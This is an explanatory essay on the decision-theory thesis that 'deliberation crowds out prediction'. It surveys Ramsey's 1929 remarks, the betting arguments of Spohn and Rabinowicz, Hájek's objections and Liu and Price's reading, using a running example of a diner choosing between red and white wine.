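# Probabilities for one's own future decisions and for choices now being made

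## What does it mean to say that deliberation crowds out prediction?

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose, given what she believes and wants. Decision theorists usually measure belief with probabilities, so that someone might be 30 per cent sure of rain or 95 per cent sure that her train will run. But some hold that while a person is deciding what to do, she cannot assign a probability to what she will do. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who in the 1920s gave the first systematic account of probability as degree of belief, and decision theorists have argued over it since the late 1970s.

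Alan Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, illustrates the claim with a choice of wine before arguing against it. A diner will have either red or white with her meal tonight. She usually drinks red, so in the morning she may be two-thirds sure that she will drink it again, and hardly anyone objects to that. But once she starts to weigh the red against the white that evening, according to the thesis, she cannot rationally be two-thirds sure of red, or sure to any other degree, until she has made up her mind. The waiter, or a friend who knows her habits, can still assign a probability to her choosing red while she deliberates.

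The slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Hájek finds the word "prediction" misleading because it suggests a forecast, and the thesis is meant to exclude even probabilities that don't amount to one. For example, someone who gives each of a million lottery tickets one chance in a million of winning has a probability for every ticket but forecasts no winner. Hájek therefore renamed the thesis DARC, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".

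### Credences, bets and options

A credence, or subjective probability, is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The traditional way to find out a person's credence is to see how she would bet. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Wlodek Rabinowicz, 2002) gives an example. A bet pays 200 if some proposition is true and nothing if it is false, and a certain person would as readily buy the bet as sell it at a price of 90. Her betting rate is the price divided by the prize, 90/200, or 0.45. If she cares only about her average winnings, her credence in the proposition is also 0.45. At that credence, buying the bet gives her a 0.45 chance of gaining 110 and a 0.55 chance of losing 90. Her expected gain and expected loss are both 49.5, so she has no reason to prefer buying or selling. The two camps disagree about, among other things, whether betting rate and credence still match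 when the proposition is about the bettor's own next act.

An option is an act that the agent takes to be hers to choose in the decision she is making. Wolfgang Spohn (1977) observed in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* that what falls under a person's control depends on how finely one describes her situation. One can treat going from here to there as a single act if one ignores possible hindrances. If one instead divides the trip into steps, any of which might go wrong, the traveller can have probabilities about getting there. Likewise, the diner's option is to order the red. Whether the restaurant has run out of it is not up to her, and she may be as unsure about that as she likes. An option-credence, in Hájek's term, is a credence that one will take a particular option in the choice one is now making.

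A conditional credence is a credence in one thing on the supposition of another, written P(E|A), the probability of E given A. The diner might give a headache a probability of 0.3 if she drinks the red and 0.1 if she drinks the white. As Rabinowicz notes, the crowding-out thesis concerns only unconditional credences, so she can even think, "If the special is steak, I'll probably order red."

The thesis faces a technical problem because textbooks define P(E|A) as P(E and A) divided by P(A). If the diner has no credence that she will order red, the denominator has no value, and her credence that she will get a headache given that she orders red seems to be undefined too. Defenders of the thesis answer that conditional credence is basic and needs no such definition. Yang Liu and Huw Price (2019) point out in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Ramsey already held this view.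 Hájek, one of the thesis's chief critics, also argues for it, on other grounds.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz distinguished two claims that earlier writers tended to treat as one. According to the weak thesis, an agent who is making a choice does not give credence 0 or 1 to any of her options. According to the strong thesis, she gives them no credence at all. A diner who has credence 0.7 that she will order red wine while she is still choosing complies with the weak thesis but violates the strong one.

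Rabinowicz lists Shackle, Ginet, Pears, Goldman, Jeffrey, Schick and Levi as supporters of the weak thesis, though some of them put it in terms of knowledge or plain belief instead of certainty. Levi later reworded it to deal with a trivial exception. The thesis is appealing because if the diner is already certain that she will order the red, it's hard to say what she is still deliberating about. Levi concluded that an act she is certain she won't perform is not an option for her, even if nothing would stop her from performing it.

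Hájek disagrees, arguing that a diner who is certain she will choose red is still able to choose white. Rabinowicz raises a subtler doubt. A man may be certain that he won't resign this afternoon only because he is certain the question won't cross his mind. He may also believe that he might well resign if he thought about it. It seems odd to tell him that resigning is not open to him. So the weak thesis can be disputed, though it is much less contested than the other one.

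Spohn and Levi are the main defenders of the strong thesis. Hájek also lists Itzhak Gilboa, Huw Price and Jennie Louise, though he concedes that Louise sets out an argument for the thesis without quite endorsing it. Rabinowicz, Hájek and the philosopher James M. Joyce reject it. Joyce argued in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) that Levi's case rests on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

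The burden of proof seems to lie with those who defend the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. A person who is deliberating is uncertain what she will do, and probability is the best theory of uncertainty we have. Hájek adds that people compare the likelihood of their options all the time. In his example, a diner thinks she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to have both than to drink a shot of petrol. Levi could reply that drinking petrol was never an option, and the comparison involving port is partly a matter of logic, since nobody can have red wine and then port without having red wine.

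Hájek's other example is harder to explain away. Someone has spent weeks torn between job offers from two universities when the dean of one raises the salary by $10,000. She still hasn't decided, but it is natural for her to think she is now more likely to go there. A defender of the thesis has to say that her inclination to accept has grown, and that an inclination is not a credence.

### Impossible, irrational or useless

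When defenders of the thesis write that a deliberating agent "cannot" have option-credences, they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Some mean that a person can't have a credence about what she will choose while she is choosing. The reason may be definitional or psychological. Liu and Price argue that if a credence is just a disposition to choose some gambles over others, as Ramsey proposed, then no gamble could reveal the diner's credence that she will order red while she is choosing whether to order it. She can have such a credence if the term is defined more loosely, so they regard much of the dispute as verbal. To illustrate the psychological reason, Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, imagine a creature called Total Dice Head, which makes its choices by unplugging its own central processor and tossing it like a coin. It cannot weigh evidence about how the toss will come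 out, because it needs the processor to do so. If choosing takes up all of a person's attention, human beings are a little like this creature. But that limit would come from how people happen to work, and a better-built agent might not have it.

Rabinowicz considers a milder variant, in which one part of the mind estimates and another chooses, and the credence stays in the estimating part, kept separate from the choosing. He reports that the philosopher Howard Sobel doubted that anything so elaborate happens. If you interrupt someone who is deliberating and ask what she thinks she'll do, she will usually find that she already had an opinion. Hájek finds the thesis least believable for groups. Firms and committees deliberate, and people ascribe beliefs to them, but a committee has no stream of attention for its choosing to fill up.

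Hájek himself formulates the thesis as a claim about rationality. A person can have credences about her options, just as she can have inconsistent beliefs, but having such credences is irrational. This would add substantially to the ordinary theory, which requires only that a person's credences obey the laws of probability and that she revise them properly when she gets new evidence.

The mildest version of the ban is that option-credences are useless. Spohn stated his principle as a rule for building models, that an adequate quantitative model of a decision must contain no subjective probabilities for acts. His main reason is that they play no part in working out which act is best, and a simple calculation supports him. Suppose the diner assigns a value of 10 to the red, 7 to the white and −20 to a headache. With the headache probabilities given above, the red is worth 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4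 and the white is worth 7 − 0.1 × 20 = 5, so she should order the white. The calculation doesn't use the probability that she will order either wine, so the answer would be the same even if she had been 90 per cent sure of ordering the red.

Levi, who coined the slogan, also settles on this mild version in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). He allows that a deliberating agent can have credences about her options without contradicting herself, as long as she doesn't use them to evaluate those options. He calls such credences a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that has no effect.

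Option-credences may have a use in deliberation. Rabinowicz suggests that they help a person ration her time, since an option that looks poor and that she is unlikely to take deserves less thought. Even if they were useless, it would not follow that people lack them or should not have them. Hájek borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott: on the orthodox theory, a person's likes and dislikes about events outside her control, such as the weather, also play no part in her choices, but nobody concludes that she lacks them. If the ban on option-credences is only advice about what to leave out of a decision model, the diner can still be two-thirds sure that she will choose red while she studies the list.

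### Choices now and choices later

So far the diner has faced a single choice, but people also expect to make choices next week and next year. Does the ban apply to those choices too?

A present choice is one the agent is deliberating about now, even if the act itself comes later. A later choice is one she expects to make but is not yet deliberating about. If the diner telephones the restaurant at ten in the morning to order her wine in advance, her choice of wine is a present choice at ten, although she won't drink it until eight.

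*Heart of DARCness* gives the example of a bed and breakfast owner who asks a guest each morning whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. His answer about today is a decision, and if he says yes and leaves the toast, she can still put it on his bill. His answer about tomorrow only reports an expectation, so she can't charge him if he is wrong, though she may get cross if he is wrong day after day.

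Most defenders of the thesis would accept that division. Levi held that an agent can predict her own later choices in the same way as she predicts other people's. Marion Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, distinguished two readings of Spohn's rule, one about acts that a person can perform now and one about acts that she can perform only later, and argued for the first.

A few writers have been tempted to extend the ban to later choices. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn entertained the idea in a 1978 book and had abandoned it by 1999. A hint of it already appears in Spohn's 1977 paper, where he considers the remark that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes the low probability to be that of getting into a situation where shorts would be the best thing to wear, for example because the weather has turned hot or someone has offered him a thousand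 marks, and denies that it is a probability for the act itself.

Frederic Schick also took the wider view, arguing that a person can agonize over a choice long before she has to make it, which already makes it an option for her. But he was writing about the weak thesis. His view rules out her being certain how she will choose next month, but nothing he says there rules out her being 80 per cent sure.

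Rabinowicz, Hájek and Joyce give the remaining answer, that the ban covers neither present nor later choices, because they see nothing wrong with option-credences.

The dispute about later choices matters because planning rests on expectations about one's own conduct. Rabinowicz describes a game in which the first player can stop at once and take 9, or play on. If he plays on and his partner cooperates, he will face a last choice between 10 and nothing. Taking the 10 will obviously be sensible, but he should give up the safe 9 only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that the game will get that far and that he will then take the 10. If he can have no credence about his own last move, he cannot make this comparison. Somebody who signs a mortgage or enrols in a four-year degree is in much the same position, and so is anyone who makes a promise, since she ought to have some idea whether she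 will keep it. Yet it is also unsettling when a person only predicts his own conduct. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who comes into some money and announces that he will gamble it away. He agrees that there are better uses for it, but says he is only predicting what he will do, not defending it, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same.

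## Where did Ramsey draw the line between present and future choices?

Ramsey's remarks on the subject amount to a few sentences and a footnote in *General Propositions and Causality*, which he wrote in the summer of 1929, a few months before he died at 26. R. B. Braithwaite lightly edited the paper and published it in a posthumous collection of Ramsey's work, *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1931). In the preface, G. E. Moore warned that these last papers are especially hard to follow because Ramsey wrote them chiefly for himself.

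The essay is about causal laws. Ramsey held that such a law is a rule for forming expectations, of the form "whenever I meet one of these, I'll expect one of those", rather than a statement of fact. People rely on these rules when they deliberate, to work out what would happen if they did one thing or another.

### The passages of 1929

Ramsey imagines a man who leaves a cake uneaten because he believes that if he eats it he will be ill. Ramsey first treats this belief as an either-or statement: either the man won't eat the cake or he will be ill. With most either-or statements, a person might try to find out whether each part is true. But the man isn't trying to discover whether he will eat the cake, because that is "something within our power to make true or false".

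Often a person thinks only that he would probably be ill if he ate the cake. Ramsey points out that this probability can't be his degree of belief that either he will leave the cake alone or he will be ill. If he is 99 per cent sure that he will leave it alone, he must be at least 99 per cent sure of the either-or statement, even if he thinks the cake is harmless. He is guided by his conditional credence that he will be ill given that he eats the cake. Ramsey, who writes p for the act, says that a person can have this conditional credence "without a definite degree of belief in p, p not being an intellectual problem".

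Taken literally, that is weaker than the strong thesis, because it means only that the man doesn't need a credence about whether he will eat the cake, not that he can't have one. A defender of the strong thesis has to rely on the last few words and argue that if the man isn't trying to answer whether he will eat the cake, he may have no opinion on it that could come in degrees. But people have credences about many questions they aren't trying to answer. The diner may be nearly sure that the restaurant still has green walls without ever having thought about it.

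In a footnote to the sentence about making something true or false, Ramsey writes that one can take one's "future voluntary action as an intellectual problem" and ask, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but "only by dissociating one's future self". Liu and Price take him to mean that an agent lacks credences only about her present actions.

A few pages later Ramsey asks why people think of the past as settled. He says that present events can plainly change our opinion of it. Wet streets in the morning, for example, are evidence that it rained in the night. But he holds that a "present volition", meaning a choice that a person is now making, is for her "irrelevant to any past event". To other people, or to ourselves in the future, the same volition can be a sign of the past. A waiter who sees a diner order the red again may infer that she enjoyed it last week. But while she is choosing, she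 can't treat ordering the red as a way to make it more likely that last week's bottle was good. Ramsey concludes: "In a sense my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency."

In the footnote, a person forecasts what her future self will do, while in the later passage her future self looks back at what she is doing now and draws conclusions about still earlier events. Ramsey explicitly groups the future self with other people in the later passage, and "dissociating" suggests the same idea in the footnote. But looking back on a choice is not the same as forecasting one, so the footnote is the only place where he allows a person to treat her own later act as something to find out. The word "only" in the later passage gives some indirect support for this. If my present action is the only ultimate contingency, then what I do next week is not one, and I can presumably estimate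 it as I would anything else.

### What "dissociating" requires

Ramsey doesn't explain what he means by "present", but the line has to depend on whether the person's current deliberation will settle what she does. He can't have meant simply to separate acts done now from acts done later, because nearly every act that a person deliberates about is still to come, as when the diner orders wine by telephone in the morning.

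On an undemanding reading, a person dissociates her future self just by leaving the decision to it. When the owner asks the bed and breakfast guest whether he expects to order toast tomorrow, he thinks about what he usually has and leaves the decision until morning. Liu and Price's interpretation needs only this kind of dissociation, which is neither strange nor cold.

Ramsey's own example, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", suggests a harder case. The question is for someone who has already given up smoking or started getting up at five. She has made the decision, so she isn't leaving it to her future self. To ask whether it will last, she has to consider her resolution as one fact among others about a person with a certain record. She also asks what she will be *able* to do, which suggests that she might try and fail.

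That may look like an evasion. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* uses the same verb for the worry that a person who treats her coming choices as mere features of her situation is dissociating herself from her own agency, and so in some sense denying responsibility for what she does. But even if the worry is justified, that would not show that she can't have a credence about her later act, and Ramsey says outright that she can treat such an act as an intellectual problem. The text is compatible with both readings, and on either one she has to stop treating the later act as something for her present deliberation to settle.

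### Price's arguments and Hájek's replies

In *Time for Pragmatism*, Huw Price (2023) finds the crowding-out thesis in Ramsey's phrase "ultimate contingency". He explains that a deliberating agent must treat the act she is considering as probabilistically independent of everything she has a credence about, though other people, or she herself at other times, may treat it as evidence. He would correct Ramsey on two points. First, the independence extends beyond past events, since someone deciding whether to move his barometer's needle by hand shouldn't take his choice as evidence about today's or tomorrow's weather. Second, some past events may not be independent of what a person now chooses, a possibility Price takes seriously because it might help make sense of quantum theory.

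However, an event can be independent of other things and still have a probability. A fair coin's landing heads is independent of yesterday's weather, but it still has a probability of one half. Price presents the independence as a consequence of the thesis. To argue from Ramsey's remark to the thesis, he needs a further premise.

An earlier argument of his offers one, about evidence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl thought that people have evidence about how they will choose but should ignore it. Price replied that, from the chooser's own perspective, there isn't any such evidence in the first place. Hájek reconstructs the argument and adds the premise it seems to rely on:

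1. While you are deliberating, you have no evidence about how you will choose.
2. Your credences should reflect your evidence.
3. So you should have no credence about how you will choose.

Hájek rejects the first premise. The diner knows what she ordered on other evenings and what people like her tend to order. She may also notice a slight inclination towards the red that nobody else can detect, so she has more evidence than the waiter. His objection to the second premise is that credences should also reflect a person's priors, the probabilities she starts from before the evidence comes in. She may have had a prior for this choice long before she had to make it. He also doubts that the conclusion follows. Someone in the middle of a maze with no evidence about whether she will turn left or right might reasonably give each a probability of one half. This uses the principle of indifference,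 the rule of giving equal probabilities to possibilities one has no reason to distinguish. The principle leads to paradoxes if applied everywhere, but Hájek notes that even its critics rely on it in some cases.

The objection to the first premise seems to me common sense, and it is hard to answer. The diner does not forget her record when she opens the wine list. Price could say that she has no *use* for the record while she is choosing, but that is a different claim and would support only a weaker conclusion.

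Hájek also doubts that Ramsey gives any argument for the thesis. The nearest thing he can find is the idea that some evidence from the past is available to other people but not to the agent. But Ramsey wrote that a person's choice gives her no evidence about the past, whereas this argument needs the past to give her no evidence about her choice. Irrelevance is normally symmetric, but if Ramsey meant the second claim, Hájek finds it surprising that he wrote the first. Hájek also thinks that Ramsey would have been happy for people to have credences without evidence, since that is what priors are.

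The crowding-out thesis may explain the direction of Ramsey's remark. Let A be the diner's ordering the red and E be the fact that last week's bottle was good. She can express the irrelevance of her choice to E as P(E|A) = P(E|not-A), which doesn't involve any credence that she will order the red. But to say that E is irrelevant to her choice, she would normally say that P(A|E) = P(A), and according to the thesis she has no P(A). So somebody who accepted the thesis would naturally put the point the way Ramsey did. This doesn't prove that he accepted it, since he was discussing the past and may not have had the thesis in mind, but the direction of the remark is no evidence against reading him that way.

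Price also argued, in 2012, that a deliberating agent has a special authority over what she will do, which "trumps" any mere prediction and leaves the prediction unjustified. Hájek replies that this is backwards, because being an authority on something is normally a reason to have an opinion about it. If the diner has this authority and the waiter does not, the waiter should be the one without a credence.

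Liu and Price answer with a story about Miss Marple. Until lunch she was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it. At lunch she discovered new evidence, and now she is pacing the garden, working out what it means. A police constable who missed the evidence can keep his old opinion, but Marple's is in suspense because she knows more than he does. This shows that a better-informed person can be the one without a settled credence, but not that she must be, since Marple might well say as she paces that it's probably still the butler.

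Hájek and Price also seem to have different kinds of authority in mind. Hájek is thinking of someone who is well informed, and Price of someone more like an umpire, whose call makes the ball out for the purposes of the match. Liu and Price make a similar comparison with electronic line-calling in tennis, where guesses about the ruling no longer count once it has been made. But a guess can be reasonable until then, just as tonight's forecast can be a good one even though tomorrow's weather will override it. So the diner's authority explains why her decision replaces any earlier forecast of it, but not why she couldn't have had a forecast while she was deciding. She also doesn't have this authority over next Tuesday's wine, unless she can order it now.

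### Joyce's evidential autonomy

Joyce accepts option-credences, but in a 2007 article that Liu and Price quote, he argued that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not make her beliefs about what she will do fit the evidence she already has. He called this the evidential autonomy thesis. The diner's past orders may make it two-thirds likely that she will have the red, but she may become certain that she will have the white without learning anything new about her habits.

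In most matters that would be wishful thinking, but Joyce allows it here because he thinks beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. He takes this idea from the philosopher David Velleman and builds it into a model of how people deliberate. If believing that she will choose the white makes the diner choose it, and the same is true of the red, she will have good evidence for whichever belief she adopts.

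A footnote in the 2007 article limits this freedom to acts that the agent is now deliberating about and that she sees as depending exclusively on what she decides. Joyce adds that it does not cover acts that will result from future deliberations. This limit makes sense given his explanation. If the diner believes tonight that she will order the white next Tuesday, her belief doesn't usually bring it about, because she will look at the list again on Tuesday.

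The second condition matters when a decision made now has to be carried out over a long time. Suppose a woman is deciding today whether to run every morning for a year. She is deliberating about those runs now, so if the first condition were enough, she could ignore that she has given up every February so far. But the runs don't depend exclusively on today's decision, so she has to take her record into account, like the person in Ramsey's footnote who wonders if she can keep it up.

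Liu and Price doubt that self-fulfilment can explain evidential autonomy on its own. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Landing face up makes either sentence true. But before the toss, a person can have evidence about how the coin will land, and she has no reason to ignore it. Similarly, the diner's final belief about her order will be true whichever wine she picks. That doesn't explain why she may ignore her evidence beforehand, so something else must distinguish deliberating from tossing a coin.

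### Two ways of knowing one's own mind

Liu and Price find the difference in the work of the philosopher Richard Moran, who wrote a 2001 book on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain today, you search your memory for evidence of what you thought. If she asks whether you believe that it is raining now, you look out of the window. You answer a question about your own mind by considering the weather. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about your belief to what the belief is about.

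As Liu and Price explain, Moran distinguishes two routes to knowledge of one's own mind. A person takes the theoretical route when she gathers evidence about herself, as she might about anybody else, and the deliberative route when she makes up her mind and thereby comes to know what she thinks. Moran argues that nobody could rely on the theoretical route alone, because a person who treated all her thoughts as evidence about herself, and never made up her mind about anything, would have no beliefs to discover.

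Moran applies the distinction to action too. When a person asks herself "What am I going to do now?", she normally thinks about what is worth doing, not about her own psychology. Once the diner has settled on the white, she knows she will order it and can tell a friend. She has learned an ordinary fact about herself, but not by studying her past orders.

This would explain why the ban on option-credences applies only to the agent herself and only to the present. Looking out of the window doesn't tell you whether your sister believes it is raining, or whether you believed it yesterday. The diner can settle what she will drink tonight by comparing the wines, but she needs evidence to determine what her sister will drink or, usually, what she herself will drink next Tuesday. A puzzle that Moore noticed is limited in the same way. It is very odd to say "I believe it's raining, but it isn't",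 but not to say "She believes it's raining, but it isn't" or "I believed it was raining, but it wasn't".

Liu and Price conclude that a person who takes the deliberative route sets the theoretical one aside, and that the crowding-out thesis is this same point applied to action. In their bed and breakfast example, the guest wrongly forecasts his breakfast every day for a week, and the owner then asks sarcastically whether he will have toast today, and whether he *expects* to order toast today. The guest might struggle with the second question for ordinary reasons. He may be unable to think about two things at once before breakfast, or his expectations may be changing as he makes up his mind. The question may also be pointless, because he is about to answer the first one. But Liu and Price think Moran offers a deeper reason, which is that in this setting the second question only repeats the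 first.

For the same reason, Liu and Price consider Joyce's thesis a little too weak. Joyce says that a deliberating agent *need not* follow her evidence, as though she could choose whether to follow it. They think she has no such choice, because by deliberating she has left the theoretical route.

The guest could probably answer the second question as the owner meant it, though he might understandably hear it as a repetition of the first. He might say, "I haven't decided, but I usually do," and she might sensibly start slicing the bread. Moran's claims leave room for this, because he describes what people *ordinarily* do and allows that a person may have a purely predictive basis for knowing how he will act.

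Liu and Price consider a guest whose phone predicts his order from his past behaviour while he is still thinking. They reply that the phone is not part of the agent, because it doesn't share responsibility for what he decides. That may be right about the phone, but the guest also remembers his own breakfasts, and it would be strange to deny that his memory is part of him. Liu and Price can accept that he remembers an earlier estimate, and they admit that one could still call it a credence, but they think it no longer plays a credence's normal role once he starts to deliberate.

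Liu and Price also limit the ban. They allow an agent to have credences that rest on earlier, tentative deliberation, and exclude only those she bases on theoretical evidence about herself while deliberating. This matters for decisions that take a long time, such as the choice between two universities that Hájek used against the thesis. The person with the two offers doesn't weigh them continuously for weeks. On the bus home she may review her thinking so far and give herself a 60 per cent chance of accepting the better-paid job. If the ban applies only while she is weighing the offers, it doesn't rule this out, and Hájek's example is much less of a problem for it.

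### Is the disagreement only about words?

Liu and Price argue that Ramsey, Levi and Joyce mostly agree but use words differently. On their reading of Ramsey, a belief must be responsive to evidence, and an intention is not a belief. The diner has grounds to believe that she will order the white only once she has formed the intention to order it. For Joyce, an intention partly consists of a special, self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. Levi denies that a deliberating agent can predict her act, and Liu and Price take him to mean a prediction based on ordinary evidence. When Joyce says that she does predict it, he means that she is forming an intention.

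Levi and Joyce both deny that an agent's credence that she will do something should affect how she evaluates it. Joyce wrote in 2002 that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. He also called the probabilities of acts "a kind of epiphenomena" in decision theory, and Levi described them in much the same way in 2007. Ramsey, Levi and Joyce also agree that whatever is special about present choices does not extend to later ones.

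But some of the disagreement about present choices remains even after the terms are translated. Joyce thinks that option-credences are compulsory, because we can't otherwise explain how an agent's decision causes her to act, while Levi saw no need for them. Another question is what the diner may believe when she first picks up the wine list. Her past orders make her two-thirds sure that she will order the red. Joyce says only that she need not stick to this evidence, which seems to leave her free to do so for the time being. Liu and Price ask what he would say about the start of deliberation, and then argue that she has no such freedom. If they are right, Joyce was wrong about what she can believe, and not just about terminology.

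Liu and Price note that both sides recognise a state that comes in degrees and is about the act, whether one calls it an intention or a belief. But whether it counts as a belief can also affect the diner's other credences, because a credence has to fit with the rest of what she believes. Suppose that the diner, who gave a headache a probability of 0.3 with the red and 0.1 with the white, is evenly torn between the two. If being evenly torn means having a credence of 0.5 that she will order each wine, her credence that she will get a headache should be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.2. If it is only a state of her will, she has no way to combine the two figures until she has chosen, and can say only that her chance of a headache depends on what she orders.

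## Do the betting arguments rule out probabilities for later choices too?

Several arguments for the strong thesis start from the old idea that a credence is a readiness to bet. If it is, we can test whether the diner has a credence that she will order the red by offering her a bet on it and seeing how she responds. Bets on a choice she is making now are very odd, but she can also bet on what she will drink next Tuesday, and it isn't obvious that those bets are any less odd.

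### Ramsey's gambles

In the 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey took the strength of a belief to be the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, and rejected the idea that it is the intensity of a feeling. In this sense people are betting all the time. Someone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run, and if she doubted it enough she would stay at home.

Liu and Price describe the model that Ramsey built on this idea. A gamble gives a person one good, α, if a proposition p is true, and another, β, if p is false. If P(p) is her credence in p, and U measures how much she values each good, the gamble is worth P(p) × U(α) + (1 − P(p)) × U(β) to her. Ramsey worked backwards from this formula, using a person's preferences among gambles to calculate both her credences and how much she values things. This is possible if her preferences cover a large enough range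 of gambles and are consistent in certain ways. Liu and Price compare the gambles to a bank of switches that the person is free to turn on or off, and one can infer her beliefs from the pattern of settings.

The method breaks down when the belief is about one of the switches. Suppose a woman can accept or decline gamble A, which wins her 10 if it rains tomorrow and loses her 5 if it doesn't. Her credence in rain is 0.4, so A is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5, or 1. To find her credence that she will accept A, we would have to offer her a further gamble, B, on whether she accepts it. Let B pay 3 if she accepts A and 2 if she declines it. She then has four possibilities:

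| What she does | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|
| Accepts A and B | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Declines A, accepts B | 2 |
| Accepts A, declines B | 1 |
| Declines both | 0 |

She should accept both gambles. The table doesn't include her credence that she will accept A, and no such credence would change her answer. B is just a reward of 3 for accepting A and 2 for declining it. If we raised the 2 to 6, she would decline A, which would show only that she prefers 6 to 4.

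Liu and Price regard the same gamble as "quite unproblematic" when it concerns another occasion. If the woman won't get the chance to accept A until next month, she can't make that choice today. The most she would pay today for a bet that she will accept it depends on how likely she thinks she is to do so. They add that the occasion could even be in the past, provided she has forgotten what she did.

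That seems hasty for the future case. If she buys the bet today and remembers it next month, she will have an extra reason to accept A, so the bet will influence the choice whose probability it was meant to measure. This difficulty is central to the dispute over a shorter, older argument of Spohn's.

### A bet on the red

Spohn wrote in 1977 that a person's subjective probabilities are generally reflected in her readiness to accept bets at suitable odds and for small stakes. He argued that the odds don't matter when the bet is on her own act. She accepts the bet if the gain is large enough to make that act the best one available, and otherwise she refuses it.

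Rabinowicz illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose that the white is now worth 4 more to the diner than the red, with value and money measured on the same scale. A friend offers her a bet on the red that costs 10 and pays 15. If she takes it and orders the red, her profit of 5 more than makes up for the 4 she loses by not having the white, so the bet is worth taking. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, her profit would be only 2, and she does better to refuse it and order the white. Yet the price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases. A betting rate for ordering the red would be a single ratio, so it would settle both cases in the same way.

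A bet that costs 100 and pays 105 if she orders the red brings the same profit of 5 as one that costs 1 and pays 6. By Spohn's reasoning she should accept both, although the price is about 95 per cent of the prize in the first and 17 per cent in the second. So there is no ratio of price to prize above which she starts to refuse. If credences are betting rates, she doesn't have a credence that she will order the red.

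Most people would hesitate before risking 100 to win 5, even on something they control, and Rabinowicz explains why. The argument works only if the diner is certain that she will order the red once she has taken the bet. She may be certain that she'll get the red if she decides on it, and still be unsure that she will decide on it. If she takes the bet that costs 10 and then orders the white, she ends up with 4 − 10, or −6. Without the bet she could have had 4. A short calculation shows that the bet is worth taking only if she is more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent, sure that she would go on to order the red. For the bet that costs 100, the figure is 99 per cent, and for the one that costs 1 it is 50 per cent. So the odds matter after all, as soon as she has any doubt about herself. (These are credences about what she would do *if* she took the bet, which the strong thesis allows.)

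She would have no doubt if she were certain that she always does what is best for her. But then, before anyone offered her a bet, she would also be certain that she won't order the red, and the weak thesis says she can't be certain of this while she is choosing. Spohn would be defending the strong thesis by giving up the weak one, which he almost certainly didn't intend.

### When the offer changes the odds

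Rabinowicz therefore repairs the argument so that it no longer depends on certainty. The diner prefers the white, so at first she thinks she is unlikely to order the red. Then her friend offers her the bet that costs 10 and pays 15. She now thinks she will probably take it, because with the bet the red becomes her best choice. She also thinks that if she takes it, she will probably order the red. So her credence that she will order the red rises as soon as her friend offers the bet, before she accepts it.

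A person's betting rate is her readiness to take a bet *if* somebody offers it, so it can't depend on whether anybody does. If the offer changes her credence, we can't infer her earlier credence from her response. Similarly, a hot thermometer can't give the original temperature of a thimbleful of water, because it warms the water. And if a credence has to be a betting rate, she had no credence before the offer.

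Rabinowicz objects that this proves too much. Suppose the friend offers a bet on her ordering the red next Tuesday. If the profit is large enough, she will expect to take the bet and, because of it, to order the red. The offer again raises her credence. By the same reasoning, she would have no credence about next Tuesday's wine or anything else she will choose in the future.

He adds that taking a bet on Tuesday's wine would be a present choice. According to the strong thesis, she could then have no credence that she will take it, and so none about an order that depends on whether she takes it. A defender can answer that normally nobody is offering her such a bet, and that a choice she *would* face if somebody offered one isn't a choice she faces. That seems right, and Rabinowicz says so too. But this answer doesn't help with the objection in its original form, because the repaired argument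 was about hypothetical offers from the start.

Hájek similarly complains that Spohn's own version doesn't mention deliberation, so it should apply equally to acts that the agent isn't deliberating about. Spohn evidently wanted to distinguish these cases, since he wrote that his remark about being unlikely to wear shorts next winter becomes "out of place" as soon as he has to decide whether to wear them. But he couldn't have got this distinction from his betting argument, which is about the profit on a bet, not when the bettor makes up her mind.

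If the ban does not cover later choices too, either the repaired argument is wrong or something must stop it from applying to Tuesday's wine.

### Bets that the bettor forgets

Rabinowicz considers whether forgetting the bet could keep it from influencing the later choice. Suppose the friend tells the diner that if she takes the bet on next Tuesday's wine, she will immediately forget it. The bet still counts, and she will find out about it after she has ordered. Since she won't remember the bet on Tuesday, it can't give her a motive to order the red. She knows this today, so the offer doesn't change her credence that she will order the red. The price she is willing to pay for the bet can then reveal that credence.

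But forgetting might work just as well for tonight's wine. If she takes a bet on the red and forgets it before she orders, it won't affect her order tonight either. Forgetting would then let her have a credence about tonight as well as about Tuesday, and the argument would no longer establish anything.

One might also object that such bets are unrealistic, and that it is strange to define a person's real beliefs by how she would respond to them. Rabinowicz replies, on behalf of the thesis's defenders, that ordinary betting rates already rely on quite unrealistic assumptions. If a stranger offers you a bet on a horse, you may well suspect that he knows something about the horse, and your credence that it will win may fall. Theorists avoid this problem by imagining a bookmaker without hidden motives, or offers that come from a random device. A bet that the bettor instantly forgets is stranger,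 but not contradictory.

The defenders can then reply that if the diner has to decide about the bet and the wine at the same moment, she has no time to forget. Forgetting would therefore work for Tuesday's wine but not for tonight's, and the argument would rule out credences about present choices but not about later ones.

Appealing to simultaneity restores a difference between present and later choices, but it draws the line at the instant of choosing, which is an odd place for it. The crowding-out thesis was about deliberation, and most deliberation takes place before that instant. If the diner studies the wine list for ten minutes, she could take a bet in the second minute, forget it by the third and order in the tenth. She would then have a perfectly good betting rate for a choice she was still making.

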